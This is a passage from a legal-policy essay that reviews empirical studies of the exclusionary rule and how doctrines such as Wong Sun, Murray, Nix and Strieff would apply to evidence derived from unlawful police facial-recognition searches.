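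Schlesinger's position is reasonable for deciding whether to keep a rule justified only by deterrence. A legislature choosing how to enforce a new limit on AI has an easier task, because it can require agencies to collect data that nobody had in 1961. If agencies must log every face search, a researcher can count the prohibited ones before and after a state begins to exclude evidence from them, and compare the change with that in a state that relies on fines or audits. Agencies would have to start logging before the penalty takes effect, or the study would have no baseline, as in Chicago.

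### Crime rates as indirect evidence

In *Effects of Criminal Procedure on Crime Rates*, the economists Atkins and Rubin (2003) used data from 1948 to 1967 to compare crime in the 24 states that *Mapp* forced to exclude evidence with crime in 24 states that already did. They allowed for differences in population, according to an article by Paul Rubin in Prairie Pundit's *The high cost of the exclusionary rule* (2009).

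Comparing the groups matters because crime was rising almost everywhere in the 1960s. Suppose assaults rose from 100 to 120 in the states that already excluded evidence and from 100 to 156 in the states that had to start. The rise in the first group suggests that assaults in the second would have reached 120 without *Mapp*, so the estimated effect of *Mapp* is the increase from 120 to 156, which is 30%, not 56%.

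They reported an effect of that size for assault. In Rubin's summary, the estimated increases in crime ranged from 3% for larceny to 30% for assault, and most of the effect was in smaller cities. They found smaller increases when they applied the same approach to the Supreme Court's rulings on the right to a lawyer and on police questioning.

A rise in crime is indirect evidence that police changed. If officers had kept searching as before and lied about it, criminals would have faced much the same risk, and *Mapp* should have had little effect on crime. Rubin thinks that police switched from searches to methods they considered less effective. He notes that researchers who looked only at cases with excluded evidence found little impact. A large rise in crime would therefore have to come mostly from searches that police no longer made, rather than from courts freeing guilty people.

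The main doubt is whether *Mapp* caused the increases. The 24 newly bound states included New York, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and all of New England except Rhode Island, while California was the largest of the states that already excluded evidence. If crime in the north-east was rising faster for another reason, such as the heroin trade or the decline of its industrial cities, the researchers would wrongly attribute that rise to *Mapp*. Allowing for population differences helps only with causes that the researchers could measure. Police may also have begun to record crimes more fully, and officers often decide whether to record a fight as an assault.

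The pattern across crimes is also puzzling. Defendants charged with assault rarely file motions to suppress, as Oaks noted, because the prosecution usually relies on witnesses. Yet the estimated effect is largest for assault. Larceny cases often depend on finding the stolen goods, but larceny barely rose. Arrests for weapons in Cincinnati, and the number of guns and knives police seized there, stayed about the same after *Mapp*. This weakens one possible explanation for the assault result, that police frisked fewer people, so more carried weapons and more fights ended in serious injury.

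Critics of exclusion can argue from Oaks and Spiotto that police ignored the rule, or from Atkins and Rubin that police obeyed it so well that assaults rose by nearly a third, but it is hard to argue both. Defenders also have a difficulty, because the largest estimate of the rule's effect on police is also the largest estimate of the harm it caused.

Rubin would replace exclusion with damages that police departments pay to people they search unlawfully, and expects this to lead to less crime than exclusion does. In Dorf on Law's *Exclusion or Damages*, David Gold asked why it should. Damages would take money from police budgets, so departments might catch fewer criminals. The objection applies to any effective remedy. If crime rose because police obeyed the Fourth Amendment and gave up unlawful searches, damages that achieved the same obedience would have raised it too. Rubin's proposal makes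 more sense if exclusion also deterred officers from lawful searches, which would have protected nobody's rights. Crime rates cannot show whether the searches police gave up were lawful, because a burglar benefits equally from escaping either kind.

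## What officers know, what they do, and how many cases are lost

Crime rates and arrest totals are only indirect evidence of how officers decide whether to search someone. Other researchers have studied officers more directly, by interviewing them, testing them on the law or riding along to watch them work. More recently, economists, lawyers and political scientists have used the detailed records of traffic stops that many states now keep.

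### Officers who follow their cases to court

*The Exclusionary Rule and Deterrence* (Orfield, 1987) is based on interviews with 26 officers from the narcotics section of the Chicago police. The officers said that they were usually in the courtroom when a judge suppressed their evidence, and that they generally understood why. They said this had made them apply for warrants more often, or take more care when they searched without one. Losing evidence repeatedly could also hurt an officer's assignments and chances of promotion. Most wanted to keep the exclusionary rule, and feared that damages suits would make officers too cautious to search at all.

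Chief Justice Burger had pictured an officer who never hears how his case ended, and these officers did hear. But narcotics officers are unusual because they build cases to win convictions, nearly always rely on evidence they seized themselves, and testify often. They were also telling an interviewer how well they themselves obeyed the law, though not all their answers were flattering. Most of those who answered a question about it agreed that police shade the facts to establish probable cause.

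For a second study of the Chicago courts, published in 1992, Orfield interviewed judges, prosecutors and public defenders. They too thought that officers disliked losing evidence and learned from it. But they estimated that police lied between 20% and 50% of the time when testifying about searches. They also said that judges, who have to face the voters in Illinois, were reluctant to suppress evidence in "heater" cases, the ones that attract publicity, even when the law required it.

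The heater cases are a problem for Rosenthal's view that exclusion deters mostly by threatening the gravest prosecutions. If judges are reluctant to exclude evidence in those cases, the threat is weakest in the prosecutions his argument depends on. The complaint about lying has also lasted. In *Fear and Silence* (2023), the Chicago Appleseed Center for Fair Courts and the Chicago Council of Lawyers blamed a win-at-all-costs mentality in the same county for letting false police testimony thrive.

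### What officers know

Officers who want their evidence admitted have to know which searches are lawful. Heffernan and Lovely (1991), in *Evaluating the Fourth Amendment Exclusionary Rule*, gave officers in four police departments in the north-eastern United States a questionnaire describing searches. Even extensively trained officers misjudged the legality of about a quarter of them. In at least one scenario, some officers said they would go ahead with an intrusion they believed was illegal.

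Heffernan and Lovely called exclusion the least undesirable remedy for violations that are not egregious, and opposed any general exception for officers' mistakes. The first result could be used to argue for a good-faith exception, since nobody can deter a mistake that an officer doesn't know she is making. But there is a good reason to agree with Heffernan and Lovely. The test for good faith is what a reasonably well-trained officer would have known. If such officers are wrong a quarter of the time, prosecutors could defend many unlawful searches as reasonable mistakes under the exception, and departments would have less reason to teach the law better.

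In 1998 L. Timothy Perrin and three other professors published a larger survey of the same kind. They gave officers from several departments in Ventura County, California, multiple-choice questions about hypothetical searches and police questioning. The officers chose the right answer about 65% of the time. The professors argued that the exclusionary rule cannot deter officers who can't tell what it forbids. They proposed partly replacing it with an administrative system for unintentional violations.

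Two of the county's prosecutors and a psychologist objected in *The Exclusionary Rule* (Totten, Kossoris and Ebbesen, 1999) that a score of 65% does not show which mistakes the officers made. An officer can believe that an unlawful search is allowed, or that a lawful one is forbidden. Suppose a test has 50 lawful searches and 50 unlawful ones. One officer wrongly rejects 35 of the lawful searches and gets everything else right, so on the street she would make 15 searches, all legal. Another wrongly approves 35 of the unlawful ones and gets everything else right, so he would make 85 searches, 35 of them illegal. Both score 65%. The first officer is so afraid of losing evidence that she leaves lawful searches undone, which is a sign that exclusion deters too much.

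The objection is sound, and it cannot be answered from the survey. Totten and colleagues added that nobody had checked whether scores on paper matched decisions in the field. They also noted that the professors could not agree on the correct answer to some questions and had accepted more than one. That supports the prosecutors' main complaint, that search law is too complicated for anyone to follow. The prosecutors had an interest in saying so, since they wanted courts to suppress less evidence.

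A later survey did separate the two kinds of mistake. In *Arizona v. Gant* (2009), the Supreme Court narrowed a rule that had let police search a car whenever they arrested someone in it. They could now search only if the person might still reach into the car, or if they had reason to think it held evidence of the crime behind the arrest. More than a decade later, *Police officers' knowledge of Gant* (2021) found that 93% of the officers surveyed had been taught the new rule, but 67% still applied the old one. Nearly half also missed searches that *Gant* allowed. Officers with recent training were worse at recognising when they could search for evidence of the crime. A separate survey of police chiefs, *Police Vehicle Searches Incident To Arrest*, found uneven knowledge of the same case.

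These results support Oaks's warning that training is only a first step. They also matter for legislators drafting limits on AI. Most officers got *Gant* wrong even though it has only two conditions, and a face search statute with a list of permitted crimes, an emergency clause and a standard of suspicion would be harder to remember.

### Searches that researchers watched

*Suspect Searches* (Gould and Mastrofski 2004) examined officers' conduct directly, which questionnaires cannot do. Observers accompanied patrol officers in a medium-sized American city that lay on a drug-smuggling route, and the researchers then compared each search with the constitutional rules. The department had a good reputation and ranked in the top fifth nationally for hours of recruit training.

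By their conservative estimate, about 34 of the 115 searches (30%) were unconstitutional. Harcourt, in *Unconstitutional Police Searches and Collective Responsibility*, points out that the proportion was 46% for stop-and-frisk searches and that 84% of all the searches involved Black suspects. Hardly any of the unlawful searches could have come to a judge's attention, because in nearly all of them the officers made no arrest, brought no charge and issued no citation.

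The sample is small and comes from one city during a drug war. But the officers knew a researcher was watching, so they probably behaved better than usual. One of the searches was a cavity search, which Harcourt uses to ask what an observer of such a search ought to do. The officers did it in front of a witness, which suggests that they either thought it was lawful or did not expect any consequences.

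Most of the violations came from a few community policing officers who were otherwise model officers. A supervisor who reviewed searches could have identified them quickly, but judges saw almost none of what they did. Anyone estimating the department's compliance from its suppression hearings would have thought it nearly perfect.

### Which kind of officer runs face searches

The Chicago and patrol studies are compatible because they examined different kinds of police work. Orfield's officers wanted convictions and attended the hearings where they lost them. The patrol officers mostly wanted to find weapons and drugs or to show who controlled the street, and they never went to court. Rubinstein (2024), in *The Prosecutor-Oriented Exclusionary Rule*, treats the patrol officer as typical. He argues that police care more about arresting suspects than about convicting them, and often do not know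 the search rules, so the threat of suppression has little effect on them. He would aim the rule at prosecutors instead.

Supervision can influence patrol officers where excluding evidence does not. The political scientist Jonathan Mummolo studied a 2013 New York police department memo that required officers to explain each street stop in writing for their supervisors. According to Princeton University's *Police officers highly motivated by supervisor scrutiny* (2017), one officer recalled thinking, "They're really watching us now," and some stopped people only when they saw something highly incriminating. Courts had been able to exclude evidence from these stops for decades, and the memo added scrutiny by supervisors. Mummolo cautioned that officers may have changed what they reported, that the effect may not have lasted, and that he had studied only one city.

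Exclusion on its own would probably affect a facial recognition analyst about as little as it affects a patrol officer who frisks a man, finds nothing and drives away. Like a Chicago narcotics officer, the analyst belongs to a small specialised unit with its own supervisor. But the narcotics officers learned from suppression mostly because they were present when it happened. The analyst seldom testifies, and if she works for a state bureau, as in the Detroit case, she may never hear how a case ended.

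The detective who asked for the search may care more than the analyst about losing the evidence, at least in a murder case, where she will probably follow it to trial and remember if it is suppressed. An agency could also give the analyst a reason to care by telling her the outcome of every case in which she supplied a match and counting suppressions when it reviews her unit. That would take a shared spreadsheet and someone assigned to fill it in.

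### Court rulings as natural experiments

*Gant* changed the law suddenly, and researchers have plenty of records from before and after the ruling, which they lack for *Mapp*. In *The Implementation of Supreme Court Precedent*, Boldt and Gizzi (2018) used traffic-stop data from two states to test whether search trends changed when the Court ruled. Searches that officers justified by an arrest dropped sharply. Other kinds of search increased, which Boldt and Gizzi interpreted as a way around the ruling.

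Edwards and Rushin (2022), in *Police Vehicle Searches and Racial Profiling*, studied thirteen police agencies in seven states. Some states had already adopted a similar limit, so the researchers could compare agencies whose rules changed with those whose rules did not. They found no statistically significant change in how often officers searched a car when they made an arrest. They suspected that officers had switched to other grounds for searching, such as an inventory search, in which police list the contents of a car they are about to tow.

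The two results fit together. Suppose that before *Gant*, for every 100 drivers they arrest, officers in one state search 50 cars because of the arrest and inventory another 10. After *Gant*, they search 20 because of the arrest and inventory 40. A researcher who counts only the searches made because of an arrest would find a 60% fall, even though the total is still 60. Many of the inventories may have been lawful, so the officers weren't necessarily breaking the rules, but the drivers gained very little privacy. A ban on face searches could have the same result if detectives got the name another way, for example by asking a private security company to run the picture. Anyone who evaluates such a ban has to count these substitutes too.

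Edwards and Rushin found that stops, arrests and searches fell more for drivers of colour than for white drivers after *Gant*, and that police found no less contraband and suffered no more assaults. The researchers thought officers might have given up some stops they had made only for the chance to search, but said their models and data did not allow a firm causal conclusion.

Washington State provided the opposite test, of what happens when a court relaxes a rule. A pretextual stop is one in which an officer uses a minor traffic violation as an excuse to stop a driver he suspects of something else. Federal law has allowed such stops since 1996. Washington's supreme court banned them under the state constitution in 1999, then largely permitted them again in 2012. If the threat of losing evidence had been holding officers back, pretextual stops should have increased once the court removed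 that threat. Police records do not identify pretextual stops, so researchers looked for an indirect sign, a rise in stops of drivers of colour compared with white drivers.

Rushin and Edwards, in *An Empirical Assessment of Pretextual Stops and Racial Profiling* (2021), found that rise in records of 8,257,527 state patrol stops from 2008 to 2015. Most of the rise occurred in daylight, when officers can more easily see a driver's race. Asirvatham and Frakes (2022), in *Are Constitutional Rights Enough*, analysed the same patrol's records and found little or no effect.

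Asirvatham and Frakes disagreed, partly because Washington legalised recreational marijuana in the same month as the ruling, which might have changed whom police stopped. To account for this, they added nearly 2.5 million stops from Colorado, which legalised it within days of Washington but did not change its rule on pretexts. The records also omitted the driver's race in 27% of stops, and one of the earlier analyses had counted all of those drivers as non-white, which Asirvatham and Frakes thought was unjustified.

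The third and probably most important reason was that Rushin and Edwards compared changes in the number of stops, while Asirvatham and Frakes compared proportional changes. If a patrol makes a tenth fewer stops of everyone, stops of white drivers might fall from 1,000 to 900 and stops of non-white drivers from 200 to 180. Both fall by the same proportion, but the drop is 80 stops larger for white drivers, so the patrol seems to have shifted its attention towards non-white drivers. Proportions are the better measure when one group is several times larger than the other, and Asirvatham and Frakes showed that the earlier result depended heavily on this choice.

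They suggest that their result may reflect the weakness of exclusion, since an officer deciding whether to stop a car has little reason to consider the remote chance that a judge will later suppress evidence. This is plausible, but the data do not establish it. Pretexts are also very hard to prove, so the 1999 ban may never have led courts to exclude much evidence. If officers made more pretextual stops of every group in equal proportion, the gap between groups would have stayed the same and neither team would have detected the increase. State troopers mostly enforce traffic law in any case. A check on Seattle's city police gave a similar result, but the researchers had to compare neighbourhoods because Seattle's records did not include race.

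In all four studies, a court changed the search rule while the penalty for breaking it stayed the same. The studies can measure how police respond to a ruling backed by exclusion, but they cannot separate the effect of that threat from ordinary respect for the court. *Is the Evidence in on the Exclusionary Rule?* (Geller, 1981) suggested a cleaner test, in which some jurisdictions would keep the exclusionary rule and others would change it. Such a test is still possible for statutory limits on AI.

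### How many cases are lost

In the late 1970s, critics of exclusion said that it freed large numbers of criminals, and government researchers began counting how many cases were lost. *Impact of the Exclusionary Rule on Federal Criminal Prosecutions* (1979), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), examined 2,804 cases from 38 federal prosecutors' offices in the summer of 1978. Of the defendants whom prosecutors declined to charge, only 0.4% avoided charges because of a problem with a search. About 11% of those charged filed a motion to suppress evidence under the Fourth Amendment, and judges denied the overwhelming majority of these motions.

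In 1982 the National Institute of Justice, a federal research agency, drew a more alarming conclusion from California records, reporting a "major impact" on felony arrests. Davies (1983), in *A Hard Look at What We Know (and Still Need to Learn)*, reworked the numbers and called this misleading. The institute had repeatedly calculated its percentages from the arrests that prosecutors dropped, not from all arrests, which made the effect of unlawful searches look far larger. Seven former members of a federal crime task force then claimed in a Supreme Court brief that California prosecutors had rejected 71.5% of drug felony cases, but that figure was the share of rejected arrests that involved drugs.

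The government's lawyers also used figures selectively. They told the Court that federal prosecutors won convictions in more than 84% of cases where the judge denied a motion to suppress, but in only about 50% where the judge granted one. They left out how often judges granted these motions, which Davies put at just 1.3% of prosecuted cases. A drop of 34 percentage points in 1.3% of cases comes to about four lost convictions per thousand prosecuted cases.

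Nardulli (1983), in *The Societal Cost of the Exclusionary Rule*, followed about 7,500 cases through the criminal courts of nine counties in three states. He found that 46 were lost because of the rules excluding evidence from unlawful searches, confessions and identifications combined. Nardulli (1987), in *Societal Costs of the Exclusionary Rule Revisited*, repeated the study with 2,759 Chicago cases.

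| Study | Measure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GAO | Declined federal defendants, declined because of a search | 0.4% |
| Davies | California felony arrests that prosecutors rejected because of a search | 0.8% |
| Davies | The same, drug arrests only | 2.4% |
| Davies | California felony arrests lost at any stage because of a search | about 2.35% |
| Nardulli | Cases in nine counties lost through all three rules | under 0.6% |
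| Nardulli | Cases in nine counties with a successful motion against physical evidence | 0.69% |
| Nardulli | Chicago's figure for comparison with the 0.69% | 1.77% |

Davies considered his 2.35% estimate high because it relied on samples that may have been unusual. Outside drug cases, prosecutors rejected fewer than 0.3% of felony arrests because of a search, and an even smaller share for violent crimes. Most of the cases Nardulli counted as lost involved first offenders or crimes that would have brought less than six months in jail. Judges granted no motions to exclude evidence in murder, rape or robbery cases in the nine counties he studied. Very few more cases were lost on appeal. In one California court of appeal, in a year with about 10,000 convictions, 151 defendants argued that a search had been illegal, and eight won.

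These figures for lost cases do not include bargains in which a defence lawyer agrees not to file a motion in return for a lighter sentence. Nardulli thought such bargains were rare, because prosecutors know that motions seldom succeed and have little reason to offer a lighter sentence to avoid a weak motion.

The counts are also about forty years old, and the good-faith exception has grown since. Davies doubted that such an exception would save many cases, and expected one limited to defective warrants to save a negligible number. In *The Reality of the Good Faith Exception* (2025), the first large study of how often courts use the exception, Tokson and Gentithes call it the most substantial obstacle for defendants. If they are right, judges today would suppress less evidence than in 1983 even if police searched unlawfully just as often.

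### Why a low rate supports both sides

Defenders of exclusion cite these figures to show that few cases are lost because of it, and critics can cite them to show that police have little to fear from it. Both uses are legitimate, because the rate of lost cases is the product of how often police break the law and how often they lose the evidence when they do, and both of those numbers are unknown.

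A rate of 6 lost cases in 1,000 is consistent with very different levels of police compliance. If police searched unlawfully in 8 of the 1,000 cases, they almost always obeyed the law and usually lost the case when they didn't. If they searched unlawfully in 300, 98% of the violations did not lead to a lost case.

Defenders can therefore consistently claim that exclusion deters well and causes few lost cases, but they need separate evidence that officers obey. Critics have a harder time defending the claim, common in the early 1980s, that exclusion fails to restrain the police and also frees large numbers of criminals. The claim about freeing criminals is wrong whether or not officers obey.

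The evidence suggests that each reading fits a different kind of police work. Where officers expect a trial and prosecutors screen their cases, a low rate probably reflects a good deal of obedience. Bandes cites a study of searches under warrant, in which exclusion prevented a conviction in at most 1.4% of cases, but a judge had already reviewed the grounds for those searches. With street frisks, a low rate may instead reflect how few unlawful searches lead to charges. If two of the 34 or so unlawful searches that Gould and Mastrofski's team recorded had led to charges, and a judge had suppressed the evidence in one, the chance of losing evidence from an unlawful search would have been about 3%.

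A low number of suppressed face-search matches could mean that analysts obey the law or that their violations rarely lead to suppression. Suppose a state bureau runs 50,000 searches a year and courts suppress evidence from two of them. An auditor who checks 500 of the searches against the statute and finds one violation can reasonably conclude that the analysts obey it. If she finds 150, the bureau is probably breaking the law about 15,000 times a year and losing evidence from only two searches.

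## Whether evidence found through an AI lead can be excluded

Judges seldom get the chance to suppress a face match, because prosecutors seldom offer one as evidence. In 2018 New York detectives requested 7,024 face searches and received 1,851 matches, which led to 998 arrests, according to police commissioner figures reported in The Appeal's *Is This the Guy*. The commissioner said detectives treated a match as a lead and investigated further before arresting anyone. If so, prosecutors went to court with ordinary evidence such as witnesses and stolen goods. In a 2023 guide to face searches for NACDL, the national association of criminal defence lawyers, Clare Garvie argues that labelling matches as leads has largely kept them away from judges for more than twenty years.

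Exclusion therefore matters only if it covers derived evidence. The defendant first has to produce some evidence of a link between the unlawful search and what police found later. The prosecution then has to prove that the later evidence is admissible despite the link, usually under one of three exceptions.

### How far the taint spreads

The main test comes from a heroin investigation that also began with a weak lead. On 4 June 1959, federal agents in San Francisco arrested a man who said he had bought heroin from "Blackie Toy," the owner of a laundry on Leavenworth Street. The man had never informed before, and the street ran for about 30 blocks. The agents broke into a laundry that belonged to James Wah Toy, chased him into his bedroom and handcuffed him. They found no drugs, but Toy told them that a man called Johnny kept heroin at home. That man, Johnny Yee, handed over nearly an ounce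 and said he had got it from Toy and another man, whom Toy then identified as Wong Sun.

In *Wong Sun v. United States* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court held that federal agents had arrested James Wah Toy unlawfully. Prosecutors could not use his statements in his bedroom against him, or the heroin that agents found through those statements. But the majority refused to exclude all evidence that police would not have found without breaking the law. Under its test, judges ask whether police got the evidence "by exploitation of that illegality" or by some sufficiently different means. Wong Sun's own confession was admissible, even if his arrest was also unlawful, because he had been released after a lawful hearing and returned voluntarily several days later to make it.

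The prosecution could also use the heroin against Wong Sun, because the agents had not invaded his privacy when they took it from Yee. The same rule would limit how well exclusion can deter prohibited uses of AI. If an unlawful search of plate-reader records leads police to a courier, and the courier names his supplier, the supplier usually cannot object to the search.

### Lawful routes to the same evidence

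In *Wong Sun*, the Supreme Court repeated Justice Holmes's 1920 remark that facts the government learns unlawfully do not become "sacred and inaccessible." Prosecutors may still prove them if police also learned them from an independent source. In *Murray v. United States* (1988), federal agents unlawfully entered a Boston warehouse and saw bales of marijuana. They left, obtained a search warrant without mentioning what they had seen, and went back for the bales. The Court said the bales were admissible if what the agents saw had neither prompted them to seek the warrant nor affected the magistrate's decision to grant it.

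The inevitable discovery exception applies when police obtained evidence unlawfully but would have found it lawfully. The leading case is *Nix v. Williams* (1984). Iowa police unlawfully questioned Robert Williams without his lawyer, and he led them to the body of a child he had killed. About 200 volunteers were already searching the area. The Supreme Court allowed evidence about the body because the prosecution had shown that the searchers would more likely than not have found it anyway.

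Surveillance technology makes inevitable discovery easier to prove because it gives police more ways to identify the same person. *People v Francisco* (Powell, 2026) describes a Bronx murder case in which a detective read a licence plate from video, followed the car to New Jersey with plate-reader data and found the owner in motor vehicle records. If another officer had also run a forbidden face search on the killer, prosecutors could have argued that the detective would have identified him through the car anyway. A department that checks plate readers in every case can make this argument whenever a suspect drives near a camera. Excluding evidence from banned face searches will then matter mostly in cases where the software was the only way to identify the suspect.

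### Utah v. Strieff

Attenuation is the hardest exception to predict, because it depends on how close the link is between the unlawful act and the evidence. Justice Blackmun wrote the Supreme Court's opinion in *Brown v. Illinois* (1975), about a murder suspect whom police had arrested without probable cause. They told him of his rights to silence and a lawyer, and he then made two incriminating statements, the first within two hours of the arrest. The Court suppressed them, holding that the warnings alone did not break the link. Courts still use its three factors:

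1. How much time passed between the unlawful act and the discovery of the evidence.
2. Whether anything intervened between them.
3. How purposeful and flagrant the misconduct was, which counts most.

Forty-one years later the Court applied these factors to a database check. After a caller reported drug dealing at a house in South Salt Lake City, Detective Douglas Fackrell watched it on and off for about a week and saw visitors leave after a few minutes. When Edward Strieff came out, Fackrell followed him to a shop's car park, stopped him and asked for identification. A dispatcher ran Strieff's details and found a warrant for a traffic violation. Fackrell arrested him on that warrant, searched him and found methamphetamine. Utah conceded that the stop was unlawful, because Fackrell had no good reason to suspect Strieff himself.

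Justice Thomas's majority opinion in *Utah v. Strieff* (2016) allowed the drugs as evidence, by 5 votes to 3. He accepted that the first factor favoured Strieff, since only minutes had passed. But he thought the warrant was an intervening event that strongly favoured the state. It was valid, it predated the investigation, and once Fackrell knew of it he had a duty to arrest Strieff. On the third factor, Thomas saw two careless mistakes in a genuine investigation and no sign of a wider practice.

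Justice Sotomayor replied that nothing about the case was isolated. Utah had more than 180,000 misdemeanour warrants on file, and state and federal databases held more than 7.8 million warrants, mostly for minor offences. In Newark, police had stopped 52,235 pedestrians in four years and checked 39,308 of them for warrants. Federal investigators found that officers had not given adequate grounds for about 93% of the stops that included a warrant check.

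Justice Kagan's dissent disputed the second factor. The idea comes from accident law, where an event breaks the chain of causes only if nobody could have foreseen it. Kagan argued that finding a warrant was foreseeable, because Fackrell had testified that checking for warrants was normal practice, and California alone had 2.5 million outstanding, equal to about 9% of its adults. Her argument is stronger if the aim is deterrence, because an officer who knows that roughly one unlawful stop in eleven will produce a warrant has a reason to make more of them. Thomas's point about the duty to arrest explains only why the arrest was lawful.

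*Strieff* helps police only if they learn of the warrant before they search. In *People v Gonzalez*, Collins (2025) suppressed a loaded pistol that New York officers had found on a man after chasing him up a staircase without grounds. Police already had probable cause to arrest him for murder and had issued an internal notice saying so, but the officers did not discover the notice until they had arrested him.

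### Database hits and witnesses as intervening events

A face search can lead to the same kind of warrant check without a street stop. Suppose an analyst runs a forbidden search, the software returns 20 candidates, and she checks them all for warrants. If 9% of people in the database have one, the chance that at least one candidate does is 1 − 0.91²⁰, or about 85%. The true share could be higher, since many of these databases consist of arrest photographs, or lower, since some people have several warrants. Police could arrest a candidate who had a warrant and search him. If they found drugs, prosecutors would cite *Strieff*, whether or not he was connected to the crime in the picture.

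The defence's one remaining reply is that police were carrying out dragnet searches. Thomas wrote that this might change the result, though he thought the risk of damages suits made such searches unlikely. Searching millions of faces and then checking every candidate for warrants is closer to a dragnet than stopping one man outside a suspected drug house. Sotomayor objected that the majority had not explained how a defendant could prove a wider practice, and said that doing so should not take a federal investigation. The search logs that could reveal systemic negligence under *Herring* could also reveal a dragnet.

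Prosecutors can also argue that a witness's confirmation breaks the link. A robbery victim who picks a man from a set of photographs relies on her own memory, formed before anyone ran a search. This argument has the same weakness Kagan saw in Fackrell's. Police run a face search largely to get a photograph to show somebody, so the victim's choice is the result they hoped for, and obtaining it plainly exploits the match.

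Judges do examine these confirmations, but mostly to check whether police steered the witness. In the Bronx murder case, the detective asked a former neighbour of the suspect to identify the man on the video after mentioning the suspect's car. Powell suppressed all three of the neighbour's identifications because the detective had steered the neighbour. She did not treat the plate-reader lead as a problem, and the defendant's arrest stood. Under that approach, police who follow a forbidden match with a fair photo array would still be able to use the identification, unless the defence also challenged it as derived evidence.

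### Whether a name can be suppressed

A face search mainly gives police a name, and American courts are reluctant to suppress a person's identity. In January 1974 a young man robbed a woman at gunpoint in a restroom near the Washington Monument. Park police later saw a 16-year-old who fitted her description. They took him to their headquarters, supposedly as a truant, photographed him and let him go. The woman picked his photograph from a set of eight and later picked him out of a lineup. The trial judge ruled that police had arrested him without probable cause. The judge excluded both identifications but let the woman point him out in court.

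The Supreme Court upheld that ruling in *United States v. Crews* (1980). Justice Brennan reasoned that the woman had gone to the police herself and remembered the robber from the robbery, and that the police had known who Crews was before they arrested him. Crews could not escape trial merely because an unlawful arrest had brought him there. The government conceded that the photograph and lineup identifications were derived evidence. That concession helps defendants in face search cases, where police usually build the photo array around the match.

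Brennan's last reason would not apply to a suspect whom police knew of only through a forbidden search. But Justice White, concurring in *United States v. Crews*, objected that Brennan had left open whether a defendant's face could ever be suppressed as evidence. Five of the eight justices who took part, including White, thought it could not.

Four years later, in *INS v. Lopez-Mendoza*, the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that a defendant's "body" or identity is "never itself suppressible" after an unlawful arrest. Lopez-Mendoza had objected only to being summoned to a hearing. Federal appeals courts have disagreed ever since about how broadly that statement applies, mostly in prosecutions of people who returned to the United States after deportation. In a typical case, agents stop someone unlawfully, take his fingerprints and use them to find an immigration file that proves the crime.

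The Fifth Circuit (2013) reads the sentence broadly. It found that agents had clearly violated the Fourth Amendment when they stopped a man on a Louisiana highway, but upheld his conviction because he could suppress neither his identity nor his file. The court was still citing that rule in 2023, according to the page for *United States v. Roque-Villanueva* in the case index Syfert. The Third Circuit would consider suppression only if the violation was egregious. The Tenth Circuit (2006) reads the sentence narrowly, to mean that an unlawful arrest does not stop a court from trying the defendant. On that reading, fingerprints and files can be suppressed like other evidence derived from an unlawful arrest.

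In *United States v. Farias-Gonzalez* (2009), the Eleventh Circuit refused to suppress fingerprints and photographs that prosecutors offered only to prove who the defendant was, rather than whether he committed the crime. In *Davis v. Mississippi* (1969), the Supreme Court excluded fingerprints that police had taken from a man they detained without grounds, because prosecutors used them to place him at the scene of a rape. A face search that compares a robber on video with a database serves the same purpose as the fingerprints in *Davis*. On this view, it is evidence of guilt, and the *Farias-Gonzalez* rule should not protect it from exclusion.

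Prosecutors will argue for the broad reading of *Lopez-Mendoza*, and some courts will accept it. The case note *DC* quotes a District of Columbia ruling on a man whom police had identified after an allegedly unlawful arrest. He relied on a 1978 case in which the same court had reasoned that a name should be excluded if police learned it illegally. The judges replied that he had overlooked *Lopez-Mendoza*. If that reasoning covers face searches, police could still use every name the software produced even if a legislature had banned the searches.

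### People v. Reyes

New York's trial courts have come closest to addressing this question. On 29 September 2019, cameras recorded a burglar stealing packages from a Manhattan mail room. The police facial recognition unit found one possible match, Luis Reyes, and warned the detective that the match was only a lead. The detective pulled Reyes's police file, which included photographs of his distinctive forearm tattoos, and recognised him when he watched the video again. He circulated three stills of the burglar without a name, and officers who recognised Reyes from them arrested him.

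In *People v Reyes* (2020), the defendant asked Justice Dwyer to bar any results of the face search, and Dwyer refused. He wrote that a match was not reliable enough to use as identification evidence, and that he knew of no New York criminal trial that had admitted one. But the software had been "a simple trigger for investigation," and he saw no reason to invent a suppression doctrine for it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *OK to Use Evidence Indirectly Obtained Using Facial Recognition Software* called the ruling "quite right."

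On those facts, the evidence probably could not be excluded, because evidence derived from a search can be excluded only if the search was unlawful, and Reyes did not point to any law that this one had broken. Dwyer suggested that legislators might want to restrict face searches of political demonstrators. If they did, and police broke the restriction, his reasoning would not settle whether the evidence should be excluded.

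Unlike *Reyes*, a later New York case involved a breach. In *The People of the State of New York v. Zuhdi A*, a 2025 ruling reprinted by FindLaw, city police had failed to identify a suspect with their own software, which searched only arrest and parole photographs. A fire marshal then ran the picture through Clearview AI, which searches images from across the internet. Police policy forbade such searches without special approval. The marshal also obtained the suspect's driving-licence photograph, which state law generally protects. Police put an altered copy in a photo array, and the complainant picked it.

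Nobody disputed that police needed the Clearview search and the licence photograph to identify the man, and the complainant's identification was the only evidence against him. But the judge dismissed the case because prosecutors took too long to hand over records, so she never ruled on whether the identification was derived evidence. A breach of police policy probably would not have been enough to exclude it anyway.

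### One match, five arguments

A hypothetical case shows how the doctrines would work together. Suppose a state requires a court order for every face search and lets judges exclude evidence that results from a violation, subject to the usual exceptions. On Monday, an analyst runs a face search without an order, using a frame from a video of a pharmacy robbery. The software returns a match for Daniel Cole, whom nobody had suspected. On Wednesday, the pharmacist picks Cole from six photographs. On Friday, a magistrate issues a search warrant for his apartment based on her identification, and on Saturday police find a pistol under his bed. Prosecutors charge him with the robbery and with possessing the pistol illegally.

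Both the pharmacist's choice and the pistol are derived evidence, because police obtained them by using the name from the search. A court that followed *Wong Sun* would exclude both unless an exception applied.

Prosecutors could have an independent source if, say, Cole's former girlfriend had phoned police on the Sunday before the search, named him as the robber and said he kept a pistol under the bed. Under *Murray*, the judge would ignore the match and the photo array, and ask whether her call alone justified the warrant and whether the detective would have applied for one without the match. If the detective had filed the call away and returned to it only after the software produced the same name, she probably would not have applied. The system's log would help to settle that by showing when the software search was run.

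Suppose the robber had left a fingerprint on the counter and the police laboratory was due to examine it two weeks later. To rely on inevitable discovery, prosecutors would have to show that the print would probably have led police to the pistol. If there was an 80% chance that the print would identify Cole, a 90% chance that police would then have got a warrant, and a 60% chance that the pistol would still have been under the bed, the chance of finding it was 43%, which is less than even, so the argument should fail. Judges rarely multiply probabilities like this, and a judge who considered only the most likely step might admit the pistol.

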